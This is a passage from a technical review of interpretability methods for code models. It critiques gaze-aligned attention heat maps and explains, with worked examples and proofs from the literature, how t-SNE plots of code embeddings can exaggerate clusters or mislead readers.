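Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, instead trained a model to make its attention resemble human gaze. They fine-tuned a decoder of about 350 million parameters on eye-tracking data, penalising differences between its last-layer attention and the share of time people spent looking at each word. The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. It also includes an earlier gaze predictor from *Towards Modeling Human Attention from Eye Movements for Neural Source Code Summarization* (Bansal, Sharif and McMillan, 2023).

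| Eye-tracking data | One person against the others | Su and McMillan | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, Wallace study | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Bugs in C programs, Smith study | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Java summaries, Rodeghero study | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

On two of the three datasets, the model's estimates matched people's gaze better than one person's gaze typically matched the others'. Su and McMillan explain that the model estimates what people do on average, whereas each person's gaze also reflects individual habits. The 42.3% baseline in *Follow-up Attention* also reflects individual habits, because it came from a single developer's session.

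The task was easier than predicting gaze from code alone. Su and McMillan included the fixated words in the model's input, so the model mainly had to predict how long people looked at them. They also held out one participant at a time, which means the training data could contain other people's gaze on the same code.

In one Java example, people spent little time on the method name `compareTo` and more on `fco2`, the object passed to it. A version of the model trained without a penalty for low correlation with human attention still gave `compareTo` fairly high attention, but the full version matched the human pattern. Su and McMillan do not take a position on whether attention explains a model's output. Their result shows that researchers can train attention weights to resemble human attention, so a heat map that resembles it need not mean that the model solves problems as people do.

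### What agreement can establish

Agreement with people measures a heat map's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. A program that highlighted every condition, number and adjective in a task description might well match the labels of Kou and colleagues, who built them around similar categories, but it would explain nothing about CodeGen because it wouldn't run a code model.

A model may also perform better if it works differently from a person. Developers can skip curly brackets because indentation shows them where a block ends. Huber and colleagues point out that Recoder can skip them too, since the syntax tree contains the same information, while SequenceR has to infer the structure from the tokens. If SequenceR ignored brackets as people do, its heat map would look more like a person's, but it might make worse repairs.

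Low agreement may also come from the attribution method. CodeGen, for example, had alphas of −0.17 and 0.29 on the same tasks. Comparisons that need no heat map avoid this problem. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) compared how improbable parts of a program were according to a model with programmers' brain activity after they looked at those parts. The two were significantly correlated for confusing code. People and models can therefore have trouble with the same code even if attribution scores do not match human gaze.

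### Do human-like models work better?

Supporters of alignment reply that human attention is valuable even if it does not explain the model, because training on it can improve performance. Kou and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which such training raised accuracy by up to 23%. *EyeTrans* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) added gaze data to a transformer that summarises code and improved its results by up to 6.39%. *EyeLayer* applied the idea to five pretrained models and raised BLEU by up to 13.17% over ordinary fine-tuning. The improved models had an extra module as well as gaze information, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of gaze.

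*EyeMulator* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used gaze statistics to give some tokens more weight during training, without changing the model architecture. Performance improved in all 36 combinations of six models (1 to 3 billion parameters), three tasks and two amounts of training data. But these were selected runs, and a control with random token weights raises doubts about whether the gaze information caused the improvement. On code completion with Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary fine-tuning scored 81.94%, random weights 84.37% and gaze-based weights 85.13%, so random weights achieved about three quarters of the gain.

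Gaze-based weights had a much larger advantage over random ones on translation, where DeepSeek-Coder scored 65.66% with gaze-based weights and 52.44% with random ones. But ordinary fine-tuning of that model reached 66.87% in the main comparison, so the control experiment evidently used a different set-up. The largest gains, such as StarCoderBase's rise from 74.13% to 99.62% on completion, have no random-weight control.

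The improved models did not clearly attend to code differently. In Llama's completion runs, the average measure of attention focus moved from 0.80347 to 0.80345. Gaze data may still be useful for training, since it can indicate which tokens to emphasize. But better performance after such training does not show that human-like attention caused it. *EyeTrans*, *EyeLayer* and *EyeMulator* draw on the same recordings of 27 programmers, so they are not independent tests of whether human gaze helps.

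The evidence on trust is mixed. Kou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people trusted a model more when it relied on features they considered important. In their own study, 14 of the 22 participants still lacked confidence in the model after seeing the heat maps. Several wanted other kinds of explanation, including the reference code behind an answer and a map from each part of the description to the code generated from it. Greater trust could also do harm if it came only from a heat map's plausibility. A security engineer convinced by the misleading `strcpy` highlight in the earlier example would have less reason to check the detector's verdict.

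## Reading t-SNE plots of code embeddings

A heat map describes one input, while a t-SNE plot shows hundreds or thousands of embeddings at once. The way t-SNE turns distances between embeddings into positions on a plane determines whether separate clusters for two kinds of function are evidence that the model separates them clearly.

### How the algorithm places the points

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. The name stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, and the algorithm works as follows.

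1. For each point *i*, convert its distances *d* to the other points into probabilities that sum to 1: *p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²), where *k* runs over every point except *i*.
2. Choose the width σᵢ separately for each point, so that the probabilities have the perplexity the user has set. Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy of the probabilities in bits. If a point divides its probability equally among 30 others, its perplexity is 30.
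3. Combine the two directions into one value per pair: *p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*, for *n* points.
4. Scatter the points near the centre of a plane, usually at random, and give each pair a similarity *q*ᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(1 + *r*ᵢⱼ²), where *r* is the distance on the plane. These values also sum to 1.
5. Move the points step by step to reduce the loss Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ/*q*ᵢⱼ), which is zero only when the two sets of values match.

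The curve in step 4 is a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian in step 1. Under a Gaussian of width 1, a pair 3 units apart has a similarity of 0.011 relative to a pair at distance 0. Under the t-SNE curve, the pair has to be 9.4 units apart to reach the same value. A plane has much less room than a 768-dimensional space for points that are all moderately far from each other. The heavy tail was meant to solve this crowding problem, but it also makes t-SNE widen gaps by design.

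The loss also usually penalises placing neighbours far apart more than placing distant points close together. If a pair has *p* = 0.2 but *q* = 0.02, it adds 0.46 to the loss, using natural logarithms. If the values are reversed, the pair's term is −0.05, although the total loss can never fall below zero.

During the first steps, the software multiplies every *p*ᵢⱼ by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. The original paper used a factor of 4 for 50 steps, and van der Maaten's 2014 version used 12 for 250 steps. Multiplying strengthens the attraction between points, which pulls groups into tight clumps that can still move past each other.

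### Four functions on a plane

Suppose A and B are functions that parse dates, and C and D are functions that open network connections. The squared distance between two embeddings is 2 if the functions do the same task and 6 if they do different tasks. With σ = 1, the probabilities for A are as follows.

| Neighbour of A | Squared distance | exp(−*d*²/2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 0.368 | 0.787 |
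| C | 6 | 0.050 | 0.107 |
| D | 6 | 0.050 | 0.107 |

The perplexity is 1.95, so A has about two effective neighbours. The other points have the same pattern, so *p* is 0.197 for each matching pair and 0.027 for each mixed pair, a ratio of 7.4.

The plot can reproduce this ratio exactly by placing A and B at one point and C and D at another. The matching pairs then have *r* = 0, and the mixed pairs need 1 + *r*² = 7.4, or *r* = 2.5. This is the only arrangement on a plane with zero loss. The best possible plot therefore puts the two date functions at the same point, even though in the original space a date function is 1.7 times as far from a network function as from the other date function.

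### When clusters are certain to appear

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, proved that the early phase gathers well-separated clusters. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Within a cluster of *m* points, every pair has *p*ᵢⱼ of at least 1/(10*nm*).
- Multiplying a point's total *p* within its own cluster by the exaggeration factor α and the step size *h* gives a value between 0.01 and 0.9.
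- All points start within 0.01 of the centre along each axis.

Each cluster on the plane then shrinks exponentially fast until its diameter is at most

*c* · *h* · (α*S* + 1/*n*)

where *c* is a constant and *S* is a point's total *p* with points in other clusters.

The first condition is easy to meet. For the four functions the threshold is 0.0125, which even the mixed pairs exceed, so A and C could count as a cluster. *S* distinguishes a good grouping from a bad one. It is 0.05 if A is grouped with B, but 0.22 if A is grouped with C. The bound is informative only when *S* is much smaller than 1/*n*, so the clusters must already be well separated in the original space.

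The usual software settings satisfy the second condition for datasets of up to roughly 20,000 points. Arora, Hu and Kothari extended the guarantee in 2018 to a broad family of well-separated distributions, including Gaussian ones.

Under these theorems, clustered data produces a clustered plot. Linderman and Steinerberger also reason from the plot back to the data, concluding that with suitable settings both have the same number of clusters. But this applies only to data already known to be clustered. Researchers usually plot code embeddings to find out whether they are clustered, so assuming that they are would be circular.

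The guarantee also does not cover data with weaker or different structure. In one test with default settings, t-SNE tangled points that lay along a simple line in three dimensions, because the random start had folded the line and later steps could not unfold it. The same could happen to embeddings that vary gradually, for example with the length of a function.

### Weak clusters drawn as strong ones

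Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that a clear cluster in the plot does not imply a clear cluster in the data. Their proof rests on what happens when the same constant *C* is added to every squared distance:

exp(−(*d*ᵢⱼ² + *C*)/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−(*d*ᵢₖ² + *C*)/2σᵢ²)

= *e*^(−*C*/2σᵢ²) exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / (*e*^(−*C*/2σᵢ²) Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)) = *p*(*j*|*i*)

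The factor containing *C* cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every width σᵢ. The algorithm therefore chooses the same widths, and the loss has the same minima.

Adding 100 to each squared distance in the example gives 102 and 106. The distances themselves become 10.1 and 10.3, so a date function is now only 2% farther from a network function than from the other date function. Yet the probability of B given A is still 0.787, and the best plot still puts A and B at the same point, 2.5 units from C and D.

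The silhouette score measures how well clusters are separated. For each point, it equals (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average distance to the rest of the point's own cluster and *b* is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

| | Distance within pairs | Distance between pairs | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
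| Original embeddings | 1.41 | 2.45 | 0.42 |
| After adding 100 | 10.10 | 10.30 | 0.02 |
| Best plot of either | 0 | 2.53 | 1 |

Bergam and colleagues proved that for any dataset with a positive silhouette score, there is another with a score arbitrarily close to zero and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots, at every perplexity. They built such a dataset to match measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the real one. They also proved that any plot t-SNE can produce can come from points that are almost equally far apart. With 200 points whose squared distances were within 1% of equal, tiny changes to the distances produced strikingly different plots.

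An exact impostor may need almost as many dimensions as there are points, so a set of 5,000 embeddings with 768 dimensions each usually has no exact impostor of the same size. But even when Bergam and colleagues reduced the dimensions of their test data before plotting it, datasets with very different cluster strengths produced similar plots.

The impostor does preserve the order of each point's neighbours. B is still A's nearest neighbour after 100 is added, and a classifier could still separate the two pairs. The plot may therefore correctly show whether embeddings of the same kind of function tend to be nearest neighbours, but it cannot show how much closer they are to each other than to other embeddings.

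t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which can be useful, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. Independent noise spread over a very large number of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE largely removes it. A plot may therefore reveal a real grouping that noise obscures, while making it look much stronger than it is in the embeddings.

### One added point, and outliers

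A t-SNE plot can also be sensitive to a single point. If we add a fifth embedding, M, at the average of the four functions' embeddings, its squared distance from each of them is 1.75, so it is closer to A than B is. With σ still at 1, A's probability is now 0.47 for M and only 0.42 for B. At a perplexity of 1, all the probability for each of A, B, C and D goes to M, so the probabilities no longer contain any information about the original pairs.

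Bergam and colleagues prove that, in this extreme case, adding one point can make clustered and completely unclustered data produce the same plots. They also tested 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. The plot showed both clusters, but adding one point at the average of the data destroyed the pattern. In so many dimensions, the average can be the nearest neighbour of most points.

The effect also occurred with text embeddings from RoBERTa, an English encoder. Adding 220 artificial points between the clusters in a dataset of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics could halve the plot's silhouette score. Bergam and colleagues chose these points to disrupt the plot, so the result is little evidence of how often ordinary datasets contain such points. Still, it is a reason to check whether a plot changes when a few points are removed.

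Distant outliers cause the opposite problem, because t-SNE pulls them in. Suppose a fifth function E is a million units from each of the other four. E's probabilities for the four must still sum to 1, so each is 0.25, just as it would be at a distance of 1. The other functions' probabilities for E are almost zero, but step 3 averages the two directions, so E's total *p* is still at least 1/(2*n*), or 0.1 here. If the plot placed E very far away, E's *q* values would be close to zero and minimizing the loss would pull it back.

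Bergam and colleagues prove that in a t-SNE plot of a large dataset, the gap between one point and all the others is at most about 3.27 times the width of the rest of the plot, if that width is at least 1. (Their discussion gives the limit as 3.6.) In their experiments, the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary transactions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects points onto the directions in which they vary most, kept most of the frauds separate. So if a t-SNE plot of functions shows no isolated points, that is not evidence that the dataset has no unusual functions.

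### How code papers interpret the plots

*Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings* (Rabin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) uses t-SNE more cautiously than most of the papers discussed here. It studies code2vec, which represents a Java method as 384 numbers computed from paths through its syntax tree. For each of ten common method names, the researchers trained classifiers to tell methods with that name from other methods, using either the code2vec embeddings or a few dozen hand-chosen features.

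Rabin and colleagues then plotted the names with the best and worst results. For `equals`, the two classes were well separated and the F1 score was 99.3% with code2vec. For `run`, the classes overlapped and the score was 72.3%. They wrote that the plots are "not objective ways to compare two embeddings" and relied on the F1 scores for the comparison. This is a sound use of t-SNE, because the classifiers used the original features and the plots only illustrated the results.

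t-SNE does not preserve straight boundaries, so a flat boundary in 384 dimensions may separate two groups even if one surrounds the other in the plot. This makes one of Rabin and colleagues' suggestions harder to support. In their code2vec plot for `equals`, the positive examples formed a cluster in the middle, while a straight line could almost separate the classes in the plots of handcrafted features. They took this as a possible sign that code2vec leads to needlessly complex classifiers. Training a linear classifier on the original embeddings would test the suggestion directly.

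Ramadan, Islam and colleagues (2021) interpreted the axes of their t-SNE plot in *Comparative Code Structure Analysis using Deep Learning for Performance Prediction*. Their network predicts which of two C++ programs runs faster, and it represents each type of syntax-tree node with 120 numbers. In the plot, `for` and `while` had similar values on one axis and different values on the other. Ramadan and colleagues concluded that the network had captured both the similarities and the differences between the two loops.

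The axes of a t-SNE plot have no meaning, because the loss depends only on the distances between points. Suppose `for` is at (0, 0) and `while` is at (0, 4), so they share a horizontal position. Rotating the plot by 45 degrees moves `while` to (−2.8, 2.8), and they no longer share either coordinate. Both plots have the same loss, so minimizing it does not favor either one.

Ramadan and colleagues also plotted 300 programs that solved three different problems, and judged two of the problems to be more alike because their clusters were often grouped together. This inference is also unsafe, because the distances between clusters depend on the random start and on how t-SNE widens gaps. Average distances between the original program embeddings would be better evidence. Their observation that the nodes for `++` and `+=` lie close together is more reasonable, since t-SNE tries to preserve near neighbours,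 and it could be checked against a list of the nearest nodes in the 120-dimensional space.

In *kTrans*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) judged embeddings of machine code partly by how the plot looked. They plotted 30 instructions from each of eight classes and reported that the classes were denser and had clearer boundaries with their model, kTrans, than with the older models word2vec and PalmTree. Density is a poor criterion because step 2 gives each point its own width, σ. If all distances within an isolated group doubled, σ would double too, and the group would look much the same.

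Zhu and colleagues also ran a numerical test in which the task was to find the instruction that did not belong in each of 50,000 groups of five. The table gives the accuracy for opcodes (the operations that instructions perform) and operands (the data they work on).

| Model | Odd opcode found | Odd operand type found |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| PalmTree | 82.9% | 84.7% |
| kTrans | 86.1% | 86.6% |

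kTrans leads by only two to three percentage points, which is much less impressive than a contrast between clear and blurred classes. Stronger support comes from a search task in which the models had to find the matching function among 10,000 candidates compiled with different settings. kTrans reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.514 without fine-tuning, compared with 0.358 for word2vec. The search results are therefore a more reliable basis for comparing the embeddings than the plot, which adds nothing to them.

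### Scoring the clusters

A clustering score avoids judging the picture by eye. Xian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LSEM2VEC*, used a language model to summarise each piece of code and a second model to turn the summary into an embedding. To evaluate clusters of these embeddings, they compared them with the known classes by means of the adjusted Rand index. This score considers every pair of items and asks whether the clustering and the true classes agree on putting the pair together. It then corrects for chance:

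ARI = (*I* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

*I* is the number of pairs together in both groupings, *E* is the number expected by chance, and *M* is the average of the numbers of pairs together in each grouping. Suppose three programs sort lists and three search them. A clustering algorithm puts two sorting programs in one cluster and the other four programs in a second. Then *I* is 4, because one sorting pair and three searching pairs stay together. The clustering has 7 pairs and the true classes have 6, so *E* is 7 × 6 / 15 = 2.8 and *M* is 6.5. The index is 0.32, although only one program is in the wrong cluster.

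Xian and colleagues were right to cluster their embeddings without reducing the dimensions first. If they had clustered t-SNE coordinates, the index would have measured the plot instead of the embeddings. The index still depends on the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters, so a low value may reflect a poor choice of either.

Some researchers measure the distance between the average positions of two classes, but this distance means little without knowing how spread out each class is. Two averages 2 units apart indicate clear separation if most points are within 0.1 of their average, and heavy overlap if most are 5 units away. The silhouette score takes the spread into account.

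### Token types and syntax

In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand and colleagues used t-SNE to test whether code models arrange tokens by syntax. They took tokens of selected types from 100 Python programs and plotted their embeddings from every layer of every model. Tokens of the same type clustered together, but the clusters for `def`, `(`, `)` and `:`, which are syntactically related in a function's first line, were not close to each other. The pattern held for perplexities from 5 to 50, and higher values only made the clusters tighter. They ran t-SNE for up to 50,000 steps so that the loss settled, but do not report repeating the plots with different random starts.

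This plot was unlikely to show syntax even if the embeddings contained it. The 100 programs contain at least about 100 `def` tokens, and each has an embedding similar to those of many `def` tokens in other programs. A perplexity of 50 gives each point about 50 effective neighbours, so other `def` tokens can account for almost all of a `def` token's neighbour probability. The brackets that belong to it then have little influence on its position. The plot shows that token type has a large effect on distance, but it reveals little about weaker information in the same embeddings.

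Anand and colleagues also made plots for single programs, which avoid this competition between programs. They compared a plot of syntax-tree distances with a plot of embedding distances. In layer 5 of CodeBERT, some related tokens appeared together, such as `def` with its brackets and colon, and `if` with `is` and `None`. Identifiers were far from syntactic tokens, including the equals sign that links variables in an assignment. Anand and colleagues concluded that tokens clustered by type instead of syntax, and that this contradicted earlier probing studies.

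One of those studies was by Wan and colleagues, who trained a structural probe on the same kind of embeddings. The probe is a matrix *B* that transforms the difference between two token embeddings. Training adjusts *B* so that the squared length of the result comes as close as possible to the number of links between the tokens in the syntax tree:

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² ≈ tree distance between *i* and *j*

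They then measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances on Python code.

| Embeddings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT, before the first layer | 0.60 |
| CodeBERT, layer 1 | 0.69 |
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.85 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.86 |

The first row is a baseline. Before the first layer, tokens have not exchanged information, but the probe already reaches 0.60, probably because some kinds of token tend to be close in the tree. The rise from 0.60 to 0.85 is therefore better evidence that CodeBERT computes something about syntax than the 0.85 alone. A probe on an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the rise comes from training.

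An invented example with two numbers per token shows how both findings can be true. The first number represents the token's type, and the second represents the function it belongs to.

| Token | Type | Function |
|---|---|---|
| `def` in function 1 | 10 | 1 |
| `def` in function 2 | 10 | 2 |
| `(` in function 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `(` in function 2 | 0 | 2 |

The two `def` tokens are 1 unit apart, while each `def` is 10 units from its own bracket, so a t-SNE plot would group the tokens by type. A probe can give the first coordinate zero weight, and each `def` then coincides with its own bracket. t-SNE does not reweight dimensions, so a few with large differences can hide the others.

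### What DirectProbe found

Anand and colleagues used DirectProbe as well as the plots. DirectProbe groups labelled embeddings into clusters without training a classifier. If there is only one cluster per label, the labels are linearly separable. Extra clusters suggest a more complicated arrangement. Accuracy on held-out examples measures how well the clusters predict the label.

Each example was a pair of tokens. One task was to determine whether a keyword and another token were siblings, meaning they had the same parent in the syntax tree. Another was to predict their distance in the tree, from 2 to 6, and a third was to identify the type of data-flow link between two identifiers. These are some of the results for the last layer. For the keyword tasks, they cover only pairs of a keyword and an identifier.

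| Task | Model | Labels | Clusters | Accuracy per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | GraphCodeBERT | 2 | 3 | 75–86% |
| Siblings | CodeT5+ 2B | 2 | 3 | 65–76% |
| Tree distance | GraphCodeBERT | 5 | 7 | 49–79% |
| Tree distance | CodeT5+ 2B | 5 | 5 | 42–64% |
| Data flow | GraphCodeBERT | 3 | 7 | 71–94% |
| Data flow | CodeGen | 3 | 5 | 63–92% |

The results indicate that tree distance is harder to recover from the embeddings than sibling or data-flow relations, particularly between keywords and identifiers. Anand and colleagues went further, concluding that the embeddings do not contain enough information to predict tree distance. But guessing among five equally common labels would be right 20% of the time, so even 42% accuracy shows that the embeddings contain some information about it. The results also show that embeddings can contain syntactic information even when their t-SNE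 plot is organised by token type.

They also concluded that models encode these relations non-linearly, since DirectProbe usually found about twice as many clusters as labels. The detailed counts weaken this argument. For data flow in CodeBERT's last layer, DirectProbe found four clusters for three labels, with sizes of 1,208, 1,206, 1,185 and 1, so the extra cluster came from a single pair of tokens among 3,600. The same happened with UniXcoder, CodeT5 and PLBART. For tree distance between keywords and identifiers, DirectProbe found exactly five clusters for the five labels in several larger models, which is linear by its own criterion.

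A low cluster count is not strong evidence of linear encoding either. In the sibling task, each pair of CodeBERT embeddings has 1,536 numbers, and there were 2,400 training pairs. With so many dimensions relative to the number of pairs, a flat boundary can often separate even randomly assigned labels. Repeating the count with shuffled labels would show how much the count depends on the embeddings. The held-out accuracies don't have this problem, because a boundary that fits random labels fails on new examples.

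The disagreement with Wan and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first appears. A linear transformation recovered the order of tree distances well, but predictions of the exact distance for a difficult subset of pairs were much less accurate. Neither finding depends on how the tokens look in a t-SNE plot.

### Which readings are safe

The table lists common readings of a plot, with a check for each that uses the original embeddings.

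| Reading | Support from the method | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Two nearby points have similar embeddings | Often correct | Look up each point's nearest neighbours |
| Separate groups correspond to a label | Plausible | Classify held-out examples |
| A wide gap means strong separation | None | Compute the silhouette score |
| A dense group has nearly identical embeddings | None | Compute average distances within the group |
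| A position on an axis has a meaning | None | Rotate the plot |
| There are no unusual examples | None | List the points farthest from their nearest neighbours |
| Mixed colours mean the embeddings lack the property | None | Train a probe and compare it with a baseline |

A t-SNE plot can misrepresent which embeddings are close to each other, because a plane cannot preserve every neighbourhood. At most three points on a plane can all be equally far from each other, compared with 769 in a space with 768 dimensions. A simple measure of this distortion is neighbour preservation, the average share of a point's ten nearest neighbours in the original space that are also among its ten nearest on the plot. If an average of four appear in both lists, the plot preserves 40% of the neighbours. With 1,001 points, random positions would preserve about 1%.

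Repeating the plot with several random starts and perplexities shows which groups are stable. The range of perplexities should suit the size of the groups. In the kTrans plot, each class had 30 points, so any perplexity above 29 would force t-SNE to assign some of each point's neighbour probability to other classes. Researchers should choose the final plot without using the labels, because trying many settings and printing the plot with the clearest colours selects for separation between classes.

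Checks of stability and neighbour preservation still cannot detect an exaggerated gap. Adding 100 in the example leaves B as A's nearest neighbour and does not change the best plot, so both checks give the same result as before. Only a score that uses the sizes of the original distances, such as the silhouette score, shows that the separation has almost disappeared. That score would be a perfect 1 if it were computed from the plot's coordinates.

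Checking a t-SNE plot against a second method helps only if that method works differently. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that t-SNE's early exaggeration phase behaves like spectral clustering, which groups points by analysing a network of their similarities. They therefore warn against treating agreement between t-SNE and spectral clustering as independent confirmation. UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, has similar weaknesses. In tests by Bergam and colleagues, it also showed clear clusters in the blood-cell impostor and pulled distant outliers towards the other points. A more independent check would be to train a classifier to predict the property from the embeddings, then test it on programs from projects it has not seen. This would show whether the embeddings contain the property, but only changing the embeddings and rerunning the original model can show whether that model's predictions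 depend on the property.

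## How readers and researchers differ over the same picture

Researchers may disagree about what a picture shows because they drew different pictures from the same model, or because they interpret the same picture differently. Reporting every setting lets others reproduce the picture, but they may still disagree about what it shows.

### Choices made before anyone sees the picture

CodeBERT's 12 layers of 12 heads produce 144 attention maps for a single input. Taking the average or the maximum of the heads in each layer adds 24 maps, and doing the same for all the heads in the network adds two more. For each of these 170 maps, an author can add up or average the weights of an identifier's subtokens, and can show all the weights, only those above 0.05, or only those above 0.3. Both thresholds come from the comparisons with program structure. These choices give 170 × 2 × 3 = 1,020 pictures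 of one function. If the author can average any group of heads, there are 2¹⁴⁴ − 1 groups to choose from, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

With so many maps, some will appear to support almost any claim. Suppose each head has a 1% chance of showing a certain pattern by luck, such as a strong link between a variable and its definition. If the 144 heads were independent, the chance that at least one would show it is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or 76%. Across ten functions, it would be almost certain. Real heads are not independent, so the true figures will differ. Still, a single striking map is weak evidence unless the author explains how they chose it.

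If the software gives the darkest colour to the largest weight in each map, a map with weights of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 looks the same as one with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

*Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (Haji Mohammadkhani, 2023) includes a heat map of a method that CodeBERT summarised. The shading shows the last layer's attention weights for one output token, `headers`, the last word of the summary. The thesis's tables average the weights over six layers. Both choices are reasonable, but the heat map and the tables show different quantities, so a reader would be mistaken to treat the heat map as an illustration of the tables.

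Running t-SNE from ten random starts at each of five perplexities gives 50 plots of the same data. For *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2026), Jeon, Park and colleagues interviewed 12 people who regularly make such plots. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or visually pleasing, with well-separated groups. Four had done so without understanding what the settings do.

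Authors also choose which examples to print. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that researchers can unintentionally pick unrepresentative examples, and that nobody can inspect enough pictures to cover all the inputs, models and settings that matter.

### Judging distances that the method does not preserve

Jeon and colleagues also reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis that use dimensionality reduction, the family of methods that includes t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Drawing on earlier benchmarks and user studies, the reviewers classed both methods as suitable for finding clusters, outliers and a point's neighbours, but unsuitable for judging distances between points or clusters, cluster density, or how far apart labelled classes are. For those tasks they recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling (MDS), which is designed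 to preserve the distance between every pair of points.

Researchers usually chose a suitable method when they looked for neighbours, clusters or outliers, but much less often when they judged distance or density. They gave no reason for their choice in 44% of all the papers. The pattern was the same in papers published after two well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP, from 2016 and 2019.

The reviewers use "misuse" to mean a mismatch between method and task, which doesn't necessarily make the conclusion false. For example, two clusters that look far apart in a t-SNE plot may really be far apart. Nearly all the papers omitted their settings, so the reviewers had to judge them by method alone. They also found misuse in around half of the PCA and MDS cases. Their classification of outliers is questionable because Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE pulls distant outliers in.

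The interviews suggest why the practice continues. Some participants considered t-SNE and UMAP "immune to criticism", and three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to a less familiar method. Five had followed colleagues' recommendations, and two had asked ChatGPT. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. None of the 12 participants gave software engineering as their field, but researchers who publish on code models face similar incentives.

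Jeon and colleagues then interviewed eight experts who had written papers on the problem. Five blamed the excellent t-SNE and UMAP software, which makes the alternatives harder to try by comparison. Two suggested that people may be drawn to well-separated clusters. If so, a method that exaggerates gaps will always have an advantage when authors choose a method by how its plots look.

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, found similar problems outside computer science. They counted 21,249 papers that cite a dimensionality-reduction method, then closely read 71 from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Misinterpretation was common, especially when authors read the plots by eye, even though PCA was used much more than t-SNE or UMAP. The two reviews share an author, Hyeon Jeon, so they are not fully independent.

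Many of the authors whom Cashman and colleagues studied took the appearance of known groups in a plot as confirmation that the data and the method were sound, then drew new hypotheses from the same plot. In research on code models, this would mean trusting a plot because Java and Python functions form separate clusters, then presenting an unexpected split among the Java functions as a discovery. Java and Python have such different keywords that almost any embedding would separate them, so their separation is little evidence that the finer split is real.

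### How far people disagree about clusters

People looking at the same plot may not see the same clusters. In *HPSCAN*, Hartwig, v. Onzenoodt and colleagues (2023) asked 384 people to colour the clusters in 1,464 scatter plots, with at least five people for each plot. They made the plots by applying t-SNE or PCA to US government datasets at default settings. To compare two people, they checked for every pair of points whether both people had put the pair in one cluster or both had kept it apart. The average agreement was 81.9%. It was 99.79% on one plot and below 50% on another, where one of the five people saw no clusters.

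The 81.9% average includes agreement by chance. If one person clusters a ten-by-ten grid of points by row and another clusters it by column, no two points are together in both versions. The two people still agree on 82% of pairs under this measure, because each of them separates most pairs. Chance agreement is lower with fewer clusters (50% if two people divide the points into two equal halves in unrelated ways), and the participants usually marked only a few. The average therefore does reflect some shared perception, but less than it seems to.

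Participants agreed more on some plots than on others. Of the 1,171 plots that Hartwig and colleagues used to train a model, 448 had agreement of at least 90%, while 288, about a quarter, had agreement below 70%. Participants first had to pass a practice stage on plots with obvious clusters, which probably made their judgements more alike than those of ordinary readers.

The participants saw these points in a single colour and then coloured them themselves. Papers on code models usually colour the points by class in advance, so readers start with the author's grouping. That may increase agreement between readers, but it makes it harder to notice when the points would not form those groups without the colours.

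Quadri and Rosen (2020), in *Modeling the Influence of Visual Density on Cluster Perception in Scatterplots*, generated plots with 4 to 12 clusters and gave engineering students 20 seconds to count the clusters. The students counted 3.27 too few on average, with a standard deviation of 2.66. Neither number measures how much the students disagreed with each other, because the analysis kept only one answer per plot. The clusters could also overlap, so some that the students missed may not have been visible to anyone.

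They also found that the number of clusters people saw depended on the size, number and opacity of the points, and on how widely each cluster spread. For one dataset, their model of perception predicted that three clusters would be clearest at 5% or 10% opacity and invisible at 50% or 100%. An author can therefore change the apparent number of clusters without rerunning t-SNE. However, *Automatic Scatterplot Design Optimization for Clustering Identification* (2022) reports that some datasets remain ambiguous under most design settings, and that participants each preferred a different look. *CLAMS* (Jeon, Quadri and colleagues, 2023) calls this variation between readers cluster ambiguity and offers a score that predicts it from the plot and did about as well as human annotators.

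### How people read coloured words

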